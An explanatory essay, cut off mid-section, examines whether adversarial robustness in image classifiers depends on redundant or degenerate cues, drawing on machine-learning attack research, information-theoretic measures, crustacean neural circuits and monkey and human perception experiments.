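# Does adversarial robustness require redundant representations that look inefficient?

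## The claim and the background it needs

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a recognition system to keep giving the right answer when somebody deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Ordinary image classifiers, the neural networks that label pictures, have very little of it. In the usual example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern resembling static to a photograph of a panda. The pattern was about as strong as the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image file can record, and a person sees no difference. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to figures in a radiology overview, *Convolutional neural networks*.

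The altered panda is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it, even though its true class hasn't changed. Researchers had fooled simple spam filters this way by 2004 (US standards agency NIST, 2025). In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep image networks are just as easy to fool. The problem is still open, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe it as a persistent failure with mysterious origins.

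One possible explanation for adversarial vulnerability is that classifiers rely on too few cues. A person can recognise a panda by its eye patches, round ears, build or gait, or by the bamboo, and faint static is unlikely to obscure all of these. A network that uses only a few cues has no others to use when static disrupts them. If this is right, robustness requires overlapping cues that look redundant on ordinary pictures, and any training that rewards using fewer cues makes robustness harder to achieve.

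### From pixels to cues

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, so a colour picture 224 pixels on a side becomes about 150,000 numbers. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results, called the layer's activations, form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer. The final layer produces one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are.

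A feature, or cue, is a property of the input that the model detects and uses as evidence. "Cue" is the better word for the evidence itself, such as a dark patch around the eye, and "feature" for its encoding inside the network. Researchers locate features in different places. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) treats each neuron in the last layer before the scores as one feature. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) follows the now common view that a feature is a direction in the space of activations. A layer's activation vector is then roughly a sum, $h \approx \sum_j a_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly the input shows it. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the vector extends along that feature's direction. These readings are independent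 when the directions are at right angles. A layer that carries more features than it has dimensions is said to be in superposition, and its feature directions cannot all be at right angles.

### Budgets and attacks

An attacker free to change anything could replace the panda with a real gibbon, and then "gibbon" would be correct. So a claim of robustness has to come with a perturbation budget, a limit on the attacker's change stated as a size and a way of measuring it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three measures in common use:

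- the largest change to any single pixel value, written $L_\infty$;
- the total Euclidean length of the change, written $L_2$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- the number of pixels altered, written $L_0$, however large each alteration is.

The measures can give very different results for the same change. If every value in the 224-pixel picture is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and then shifted by 1/255, the largest change is 1/255, which nobody would notice. The Euclidean length of the change is about 1.5, slightly more than if two values had been switched from fully off to fully on. The number of altered pixels is 50,176, which is all of them. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) instead let the attacker alter one pixel by any amount. A network that withstands one of these attacks may well fail against the other. None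 of the three measures matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small changes to an image can have a large effect on a network's output because their effects add up across the inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the average size of a weight is $m$. An attacker who may move every input by $\varepsilon$ can raise the score by $\varepsilon m n$ by moving each one in the direction that increases the score. The limit $\varepsilon$ stays fixed as the image gets larger, while the effect grows with the number of inputs. For 150,000 inputs and a limit of 1/255, the total effect equals that of moving about 590 inputs of average weight across their whole range. The effects of random noise of the same strength mostly cancel out, which is why networks that tolerate noise can still fail against an attacker.

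A deep network is not a weighted sum, so the attacker has to search. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. With a per-pixel budget it goes like this:

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget around it.
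2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it makes the network more wrong.
3. Move every value a small step in the harmful direction.
4. Wherever the total change now exceeds the budget, pull it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

Attackers often run the whole procedure from several starting points and keep the most damaging result. Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda example with a simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the full permitted size.

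*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) defines a classifier's robust accuracy as the probability that an input keeps its correct label under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so people report the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack they have found. That share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower it. For example, Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped almost every earlier attack. NIST therefore asks evaluators to use adaptive attacks, which they design against the particular defence they are testing.

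### Training against attacks

Standard training asks a network to do well on average over ordinary data and makes no mention of an opponent. Adversarial training changes the objective to

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an input with label $y$, $\delta$ for the attacker's change and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, reduce it to a loop: draw a batch of labelled inputs, attack each one using the network's current weights, then update the weights on the attacked inputs with their correct labels. The justification for simply training on the attacked inputs is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of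 a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. The theorem assumes a convexity that neural networks lack, and the method works well enough anyway. It is expensive, because every update requires a fresh attack, and it usually costs some accuracy on unaltered data.

Robustness can also be understood through smoothness. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input, so a small constant means that small changes to a picture cannot change the scores much. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by a gap $g$, and the Lipschitz constant of that gap is $K$. Then no perturbation smaller than $g/K$ can reverse the decision. A designer can widen the gap or lower the constant. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) proposes first finding features that change little under attack, then placing a reasonably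 smooth classifier on top of them. Neither step explicitly includes redundancy, although averaging over many cues limits how much any one of them can change the result.

### The argument in four premises

The case for redundancy runs as follows.

1. An attacker with a small budget can corrupt some of the cues in an input but not all of them.
2. A classifier that uses many cues, which fail under different changes, will therefore still get the answer right.
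3. On clean data those cues repeat one another, so most of them look like waste.
4. Training removes or compresses what looks like waste.

So pressure towards efficiency lowers robustness.

The idea is most convincing in the case of a majority vote. If a classifier has fifteen cues, each always right on clean pictures, an attacker who can reverse any five still leaves ten correct votes, and the classifier survives. A classifier with only five cues is just as accurate on clean pictures, but the same attacker defeats it every time. An engineer looking only at clean data would therefore see no purpose for the other ten cues.

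The example depends on the cues failing separately. Fifteen copies of one cue would fail together, so a vote among them would be no better than a single cue. The argument requires something closer to what biologists call degeneracy, where different parts can do the same job.

The argument also depends on the attacker running out of budget, and this seems to be its weakest point. Every cue in a picture comes from the same pixels. If the budget limits the number of altered pixels, an attacker who spoils the ears may have none left for the feet. But if it limits how much each pixel can change, the attacker can disturb every cue at once, as the sum $\varepsilon m n$ shows. Whether a cue survives then depends on how strong it is compared with the disturbance, and the presence of fourteen other cues may not help.

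The premise that redundancy looks inefficient is easier to accept. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues use the term "diffuse redundancy" for a layer in which any random subset of neurons, above some threshold size, closely resembles the whole layer. Someone who looked only at clean data could reasonably call the remaining neurons superfluous, but clean data doesn't show whether those neurons matter under attack.

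Training that removes an apparently wasteful cue leaves a network with less evidence, whereas training that squeezes many cues into a small space may keep all the evidence but still leave the network vulnerable, because disturbing one cue disturbs its neighbours. Stevinson and colleagues argue that efficient encoding can cause vulnerability in this way. Li and colleagues prove a related result for small two-layer networks. Their data fall into $k$ separate clusters, each with its own feature, in a space of $d$ dimensions. Gradient descent averages the features of each class, and the resulting network is vulnerable to changes of length around $\sqrt{d/k}$, although a network that keeps the features apart could withstand changes of around $\sqrt{d}$. With a hundred clusters, that is a tenfold difference. The result supports the idea that training merges features that would be safer kept separate.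 It doesn't show that redundancy protects a network, because each input in their data carries only one of the features and so contains no redundant cues.

A preference for simplicity may not always work this way. *Simple versus Short*, a note on Bayesian statistics, describes a setting where the preference includes a bias towards error correction, which redundancy helps with.

### How much the argument claims

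"Robustness requires redundancy" means that every robust classifier relies on overlapping cues. The four premises do not establish this. At best they show that redundancy is sufficient, meaning that a classifier with enough cues of the right kind will be robust. A still weaker claim is that adding such cues tends to raise robust accuracy, other things being equal. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports a correlation between robustness and near-duplicate features inside networks. This supports the weakest claim at most, because a correlation cannot rule out networks that are robust without such features.

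Robustness does not always require redundancy. Suppose two classes differ by ten units along a single direction and an attacker can move an input by one unit. A classifier that uses only that direction, with its boundary halfway between the classes, is perfectly robust and has no redundancy. The strong claim could still hold for recognising photographs, but only if no single cue in a natural image is strong enough to suffice alone, which is an empirical question.

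### The case for fewer cues

Many researchers hold nearly the opposite view, that robust models use fewer, better cues. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) explains the reasoning geometrically. Suppose a person sorts objects by one property, and a classifier uses that property plus a second one that the person ignores. An attacker can change the second property until the classifier's output changes, while the person still sees the same object. Under the paper's assumptions, one unnecessary feature is enough to ruin robustness, however accurate the classifier is.

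*One Bit Matters* (2018) goes further and offers a proof that redundancy is a necessary condition for adversarial examples. This result and the claim that redundancy is necessary for robustness may use the word "redundancy" in different senses. If they used it in the same sense, they would seem to contradict each other, because a classifier without redundancy would have to be robust according to one and fragile according to the other. The proof in *One Bit Matters* measures redundancy by entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the features. If the two classes are equally common, fifteen yes-or-no cues that always agree have a joint entropy of one bit, the same as a single cue. On clean data, the fifteen cues therefore have no excess by this measure, even though having many cues is what made the majority vote safe.

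Recent versions of the rival view focus on the network's internal representations. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, the crowding of features into too few dimensions, and link greater robustness to less crowding. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes the network abandon non-robust features, which predict the label on clean data but which a small perturbation can reverse. The network then has fewer features to fit in. On this account, dropping those features makes the network more robust.

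The account's prediction about the number of features is disputed. Bereska and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, report that adversarial training can increase the number of features a network effectively carries. Counting features may also be an incomplete measure of whether a network is "leaner". *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) separates the geometry of a network's representations from the size of the mechanism that produces its answers, and a network could become simpler in one respect but not the other.

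## Redundancy, degeneracy and efficiency defined

*One Bit Matters* uses an entropy measure by which fifteen yes-or-no cues that always agree contain no excess. An engineer would call fourteen of them spares, because fifteen binary cues could carry fifteen bits and these carry only one. Information theory usually also defines redundancy relative to capacity. If a message has entropy $H$ and its code has room for $H_{\max}$ bits, its redundancy is $1 - H/H_{\max}$, which is 14/15 here.

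Engineers often add redundancy on purpose. The simplest error-correcting code sends every bit three times and takes a majority vote, which corrects any single flip among the three copies but triples the length of the message. Richard Hamming's 1950 code adds fewer bits, using three check bits to protect four bits of data against any one flip among the seven. Both guarantees cover the worst-placed flip as well as a random one, so they hold against an attacker who can flip only one bit in each group of three or seven.

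Copying works less well when the copies share a weakness. Three identical flight computers protect an aircraft if one of them burns out, but a mistake in their shared program will make all three fail at once. To guard against this, some designers have separate teams write the programs so that the computers do the same job in different ways, which is an engineered form of degeneracy.

### Different parts, same job

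Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally, whose 2001 review spread the term through biology, apply "degeneracy" to structurally different elements that can perform the same function. Redundancy in the strict sense requires interchangeable elements, according to *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026). The two look the same under a single set of conditions. When conditions change, interchangeable elements still succeed or fail together, but if the elements differ in structure, one may fail while another still works.

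The genetic code is the textbook case. A cell reads the code three chemical letters at a time, and each triplet, or codon, specifies one amino acid, the building block of proteins. The four letters form 64 codons, but there are only 20 common amino acids. Schneider calculates that the code is about 72% efficient, because choosing one of 20 amino acids takes about 4.3 bits and a codon can carry 6.

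Glycine, for example, has the four codons GGU, GGC, GGA and GGG in the table in Wikipedia's *Codon degeneracy*. They differ only in the last letter, so an error there leaves the protein's sequence unchanged, while an error in either of the first two letters changes it. Three of the nine possible one-letter errors in a glycine codon are therefore harmless. A random error has a one-in-three chance of being one of these, but someone who could choose the error could always pick a harmful one.

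Even the four glycine codons may not be fully equivalent. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, cite earlier work on bacteria in which environmental stress "lifts" the degeneracy of the code, so that codons for the same amino acid begin to affect protein levels differently.

A better comparison for neural networks is the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating sequence of bursts. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes a pacemaker group (one anterior burster neuron coupled to two pyloric dilator neurons) that drives two kinds of follower, one lateral pyloric neuron and five to eight pyloric neurons.

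In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder asked how many versions of this circuit would work. From a database of almost 1.7 million model neurons, they picked five versions of the pacemaker, five of the lateral pyloric neuron and six of the pyloric neuron. They combined these in every possible way with seven synapses, each set to one of five or six strengths, which gave $5^6 \times 6^4 = 20{,}250{,}000$ circuits. They simulated each circuit and scored it against fifteen criteria from biological recordings. About 2% of the circuits, or some 400,000, met all fifteen, and their synaptic strengths ranged over two orders of magnitude.

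Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that real animals also differ two- to sixfold in many of the parameters that matter to these circuits, and suggests that each animal has found its own "good enough" solution. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that a circuit has far more parameters than its output has dimensions, so many settings are bound to produce the same output.

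A count of working circuits doesn't show whether they are interchangeable. Prinz and colleagues simulated each circuit under only one condition, as Paclet and Duprat point out, and two circuits that behave alike under that condition may behave differently under others. Marder's group tested this in live crabs by changing temperature, acidity and potassium. The animals coped remarkably well with large changes, but under extreme ones their rhythms "crashed", which exposed differences that normal activity had hidden. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* found that 100 different models with similar outputs tolerated changes to the connections between neurons better than changes to the neurons' own conductances. Tolerance of one kind of disturbance is evidently a poor guide to tolerance of another. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify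 mechanistic models of neural dynamics* likewise describes neural systems that withstand some parameter changes but are highly sensitive to others.

The clearest demonstration comes from a neighbouring circuit, the crab's gastric mill. Powell and colleagues, whose 2021 experiments Paclet and Duprat discuss, triggered the same rhythm in two ways, by stimulating a nerve cell and by applying a peptide. A hormone then affected the two rhythms differently, although it acted on the same current in the same neuron in both cases. Input from a sensory nerve affected both rhythms alike. The two mechanisms are therefore degenerate when tested with the hormone but redundant when tested with the sensory input.

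Paclet and Duprat conclude that neither word describes a system in isolation. Whether either word applies depends on the output and the disturbance being considered, much as solubility depends on the solvent. This seems right, and for adversarial robustness it means that calling a network's cues "degenerate" doesn't establish anything about attacks until someone has examined how the cues respond to them.

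A useful part can also look idle when a test doesn't measure what it does. Surgeons who cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, long believed that the operation had no effect on behaviour. Researchers found deficits only when they began to test each half separately.

### Measuring the difference

In 1999 Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman gave both notions a mathematical form. They started from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a group of parts $X$ and an output $O$ it is

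$$MI(X;O) = H(X) + H(O) - H(X,O),$$

where $H$ is entropy. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish a part that drives the output from one that merely follows it. Tononi and colleagues therefore injected random noise into each group of parts in turn and measured how much of that noise showed up in the output. A superscript $P$ marks mutual information that they obtained this way.

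Redundancy is then the amount by which the parts' separate contributions exceed what they contribute jointly:

$$R(X;O) = \sum_{i} MI^P(X_i;O) - MI^P(X;O).$$

Degeneracy compares groups of every size. If $n$ parts contributed in strict proportion, a group of $k$ parts would supply a fraction $k/n$ of the total information. Degeneracy adds up how far the average group exceeds that share:

$$D(X;O) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\left\langle MI^P(X^k;O)\right\rangle - \frac{k}{n}MI^P(X;O)\right].$$

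Three small systems illustrate the formulas. Each has four parts with two bits per part, and its output is all the distinct bits in the system. In the first, all four parts hold the same two bits, $a$ and $b$. In the second, each part has two bits of its own. In the third, the parts hold $ab$, $bc$, $cd$ and $da$, so each part shares one bit with each of its two neighbours. For simplicity, the table counts the bits that each group holds and leaves out the noise injection, which would make copies of the same signal differ.

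| System | One part | Two parts (average) | Three parts | All four | $R$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Independent parts | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlapping parts | 2 | 3.33 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |

As intended, the overlapping parts have less redundancy than the copies and slightly more degeneracy. For any number of exact copies, $D$ is half of $R$, which contradicts Paclet and Duprat's claim that a fully redundant system has no degeneracy because the terms of the formula cancel out. Degeneracy also grows with the amount of information in each part. Four copies that each held all of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ would have a degeneracy of 6, well above that of the overlapping system. The ratio of $D$ to $R$ separates the cases more reliably, since it is 0.5 for copies of any size and 0.83 for the overlapping parts.

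By the same count, the fifteen agreeing cues have 14 bits of redundancy and 7 bits of degeneracy. Cues that duplicate one another can therefore score high on either measure.

Another difficulty is that $R$ is a net figure, because its formula subtracts any synergy, the information that appears only when parts act together. Suppose the output is 1 when two independent random bits differ and 0 when they match. Neither bit alone gives any information about the output, but together they determine it, so $R$ is minus one. Kocaoglu and Alexander also found that cutting connections in ten-node networks of on-off switches raised the degeneracy score. The measure could not distinguish an isolated node, which never changes its state, from one whose output holds steady because the system is robust. The effect reversed once every node had a small chance of flipping at random.

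The most serious obstacle to calculating degeneracy this way is network size. A network of 100 on-off units has $2^{100}$ possible states, about $10^{30}$, and Kocaoglu and Alexander conclude that the calculation is infeasible even for networks of moderate size. A single layer of an image classifier may have thousands of units, each with a continuous range of values. Claims about "redundancy" in such networks therefore rest on substitute measures, such as counts of near-duplicate features, which need not agree with each other.

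### Efficient in which currency?

The idea that redundancy is wasteful has a long history in neuroscience. In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed that the early stages of sensation recode incoming signals to remove redundancy. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so if the eye sent the full value for every point, most of the signal would be repetition. Sending the differences instead would take far fewer nerve impulses. *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* describes Barlow as having long held that such compression is the main purpose of the sensory system's structure.

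In a 2001 paper, *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow argued that his original hypothesis had put too much weight on compression and on keeping the number of neurons small. He still thought redundancy was important, but now because regularities among sensory signals give the brain evidence about which objects and events are likely to be present. The anatomy also fits badly with maximal compression. Each human optic nerve has roughly a million fibres, and the primary visual cortex that receives their signals has well over a hundred million neurons.

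A hundredfold expansion looks extravagant if neurons are what the brain has to save. It may be thrifty if the scarce resource is something else. At least five currencies are in play in arguments about brains and networks:

- neurons, or the width of a layer;
- parameters, the weights that a network has to store;
- bits, the capacity that a code occupies compared with the information it carries;
- activity, which in a brain largely means energy;
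- training data, the number of examples that a learner needs.

A code can be efficient by one of these measures and inefficient by another. Suppose an input consists of ten yes-or-no values, which gives 1,024 possible patterns. A dense code could use ten neurons, with five active on average. An overcomplete code has more neurons than the input has dimensions, and a sparse code keeps most of them silent. Twenty neurons with exactly three active at a time allow 1,140 combinations, enough for every pattern. At the extreme, each pattern could have its own neuron.

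| Code | Neurons | Active at once | Bits used, out of capacity | Weights to score ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 10 | 5 on average | 10 of 10 | 100 |
| Overcomplete and sparse | 20 | 3 | 10 of 20 | 200 |
| One neuron per pattern | 1,024 | 1 | 10 of 1,024 | 10,240 |

The sparse code doubles the neurons and the weights, leaves half its capacity unused, and cuts activity by 40%. If an active neuron uses one unit of energy and a silent one uses $c$, the dense code uses $5 + 5c$ and the sparse code $3 + 17c$, so the sparse code saves energy only when $c$ is below one sixth. On an ordinary graphics chip, which uses as much energy to multiply by zero as by any other number, the sparse code would use twice as much energy as the dense one. In recordings from mouse visual cortex, activity spreads over many dimensions, with variance that shrinks steadily from one dimension to the next,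 which suggests a code somewhere between the extremes.

The comparison changes again for the amount of training data needed. With one neuron per pattern, a simple readout must be trained on all 1,024 patterns before it can label them all, because nothing it learns about one neuron carries over to another. A readout of the dense code can learn from far fewer examples if the labels follow a simple rule.

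The sparse code's extra capacity also gives some protection against errors. If one of its twenty neurons misfires, two or four will be active instead of three, so the error can be detected. In the dense code, every pattern of activity is a valid message, so the same error goes undetected.

This matters for the premise that training removes what looks like waste, because training can hardly reduce waste in general. A penalty on large weights and a limit on layer width favour different kinds of efficiency. Superposition reduces the number of neurons needed without reducing the number of features. Anyone who claims that pressure towards efficiency harms robustness should therefore specify which pressure they mean.

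### Broken parts and chosen inputs

Biology offers good evidence that overlapping components help a system survive, but nearly all of it concerns damage to parts or changes in conditions. An adversary instead changes the input and leaves the parts intact.

The overlapping system in the table above shows how a system can tolerate the loss of a part but not a change to its input. If any one part is removed, the remaining three still hold all four bits. But if bit $b$ is flipped before it reaches the parts, both parts that use $b$ have the wrong value and agree with each other, and nothing else in the system can correct them. Neither $R$ nor $D$ measures this difference, because both describe the effects of disturbing the parts.

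The same gap exists in image networks. A layer with the diffuse redundancy that Nanda and colleagues describe can lose a random subset of its neurons with little harm, but a single perturbation of the image may shift the activation of every neuron in the layer.

Organisms have had to cope mostly with disturbances that nobody chose, such as copying mistakes, injuries and hot days. A defence that works against most of these can be worth having even if it fails against a few, and glycine's codons are an example. Adversarial robustness is a much harder standard because an attacker chooses the change, so the defence must hold against every permitted one.

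Some of the biological evidence may still carry over. Camouflage and mimicry resemble deliberate attacks on predators' vision, so that vision evolved with some exposure to adversaries. But camouflage visibly changes a whole animal's appearance, at some disadvantage to the animal, which is very different from changing every pixel of an image imperceptibly. Attacking a brain directly is a better test of whether the evidence applies.

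### How brains respond to adversarial images

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, did this in monkeys. They recorded from inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects, which corresponds loosely to the last layer of features in an image classifier. No one can compute the gradient of a living neuron's response, so they used a network as a stand-in:

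1. Fit a model network to predict the responses at each recording site.
2. Use projected gradient descent on the model to find the small image changes that should affect each site most.
3. Show the monkey the original and altered pictures, and record what the neurons actually do.
4. Refit the model to those responses, and repeat the next day.

Sensitivity here means a site's largest response change relative to its normal variation across ordinary pictures, which puts neurons and artificial units on a common scale. At equal perturbation size, the 21 sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two adversarially trained networks. The comparison also favored the monkeys' neurons, because the attacks on the artificial units used the networks' exact weights, while the attacks on the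 neurons relied on an imperfect model. A better model could only raise the neurons' measured sensitivity, and at the smallest perturbation the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days as the model improved.

The perturbations were tiny. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the smallest had a Euclidean length of 1, less than the 1.73 needed to turn one pixel from black to white. People asked whether two pictures were identical detected it 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. At an average length of about 4, perturbations could make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to its favourite category. At a length of 10, the sites fired at 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for their favourite category, and the pictures usually didn't look like that category.

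Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox because primate vision seems robust but its neurons are not. They suggest that primate recognition may be less robust than is assumed, or that some unknown mechanism may correct the errors, either across the population of neurons or further downstream.

The experiments on people give limited support to the first suggestion. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) blurred the input to ten image networks to imitate the eye, then built perturbations that fooled all ten at once. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, they added the same perturbation upside down, which degrades the picture about as much but no longer lines up with its contents. The adversarial versions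 influenced people's choices, but the perturbations were large, at up to 32 brightness levels out of 255. Guo and colleagues convert that to a Euclidean length of 48.7, and note that a length above 20 is enough to paste a different object into the picture.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design, in which the adversarial pictures raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. With unlimited time, the cat-and-dog version still produced 13.5% errors, compared with 8.9%, so the perturbation may have worked partly by hiding useful detail.

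They then removed both the time limit and the large perturbations. People saw two differently perturbed versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, and picked the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. Even when no pixel value changed by more than two levels (a Euclidean length of at most about 3.5 for their pictures), people's choices leaned slightly in the direction the attack intended. In one of these experiments, people chose the expected picture 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to make the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. When people were asked to name what a picture showed, they made few errors even at sixteen levels.

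Researchers dispute how far people and machines agree about adversarial images in general. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the labels machines would give to many kinds of fooling image, including patterns that look like television static. Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and variable, and that it fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Veerabadran's omelette pictures, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on which class they had to look for.

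Overall, human vision is much more robust than a standard network against the attacks that people have tried, but those attacks are weak. Researchers designed them on artificial networks and hoped they would transfer to humans, roughly as they would test a defence whose inner workings they couldn't inspect. Measured human accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, and probably a looser bound than for networks.

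Guo's second suggestion, correction across a population of neurons, is the one that best fits the case for redundancy. The experiment doesn't rule it out, because each attack targeted one recording site. To change what a monkey sees, an attacker has to shift many neurons together with a single perturbation, which will be harder if the neurons are sensitive to different changes. Guo and colleagues did not test this hypothesis.

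Other explanations are also possible. Veerabadran and colleagues list differences that may explain why people are harder to fool than networks: richer experience, vision that serves many goals, some grasp of three-dimensional structure, and feedback connections. They don't list redundancy, although a visual system with many goals might well pick up more cues. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) points to another possible explanation, the randomness of neural responses. Adding similar randomness to artificial networks made them less vulnerable to attack, in hearing as well as in vision, but somewhat less accurate on clean inputs. A brain with noisy neurons would need many of them doing overlapping work to average out the noise, so it could be both redundant and robust without the redundancy causing the robustness.

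The evidence from biology therefore shows that overlapping, non-identical parts can keep a system working through injury and changing conditions, and that such parts can look superfluous until the right test reveals their function. But it gives little reason to think that the same overlap protects against inputs chosen to cause errors. The single neurons that Guo and colleagues attacked were no more robust than the units of an adversarially trained network.

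## Whether more cues protect against an attacker

The attacks on single neurons don't show whether many cues together can resist an attack that would defeat any one of them. We can calculate the answer for a simple classifier. Suppose an input has $k$ coordinates and each one equals the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The classifier adds the coordinates and outputs the sign of the sum. On clean data, any one coordinate would be enough to determine the label.

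### A hundred cues under three budgets

To change the answer on a positive input, an attacker has to bring the total down from $k$ to zero and a hair beyond. The cost depends on how the budget measures the changes $\delta_i$:

- By Euclidean length, the cheapest attack spreads the change evenly. The changes must add up to $k$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $k \le \sum_i |\delta_i| \le \sqrt{k}\,\|\delta\|_2$. The attack therefore has a length of at least $\sqrt{k}$, which is 10 for a hundred cues.
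- By largest change, lowering every coordinate by 1 is enough, however many there are. A hundred cues are no safer than one.
- By number of coordinates altered, the attacker needs only one, which they lower by 100.

A majority vote fixes the last weakness because it counts only the sign of each coordinate, so an extreme value has no more influence than a mild one. An attacker must alter 50 coordinates to produce a tie. But the vote is weaker than the sum against Euclidean attacks, because the attacker can ignore half the coordinates and push the other 50 just past zero, with a perturbation of length $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1.

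If the network instead copies one coordinate into a hundred neurons, the copies all change together, so nothing improves under any budget.

| Classifier | Euclidean length | Largest change | Coordinates altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of 100 cues | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority vote of 100 cues | 7.1 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 copies of one cue | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No statistic computed from clean data could distinguish the hundred cues from the hundred copies, because in both cases every value always agrees with every other. They differ only in whether the attacker has to alter each one separately.

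The first premise, that a small budget cannot corrupt every cue, is therefore true when the budget limits how many coordinates the attacker can change, but false when it limits how much each one can change. Under a Euclidean budget, the attacker can disturb every cue a little, but extra cues still help because the evidence grows in proportion to $k$ while the attacker's total effect grows only as $\sqrt{k}$.

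*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024) attributes adversarial fragility in general to this kind of gap. It argues that networks often use only a subset of the available features, or a compressed version of them, and that their robustness can be as low as $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the best possible. The first two rows of the table show the same ratio for $d = 100$. A classifier that reads one coordinate fails at a perturbation of length 1, although another classifier could use the same input to withstand perturbations up to length 10.

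### Weak cues and irrelevant ones

Real cues are rarely all equally strong, and weak ones can do harm. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, give a data model with one fairly reliable cue and $d$ very faint ones. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

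Each faint cue is a random number whose mean leans slightly towards the label. With $\eta = 0.03$, a single faint cue predicts the label barely better than chance. The average of 10,000 faint cues has a mean of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is right 99.9% of the time. The strong cue is right 95% of the time when $p = 0.95$. A learner trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely more on the faint cues.

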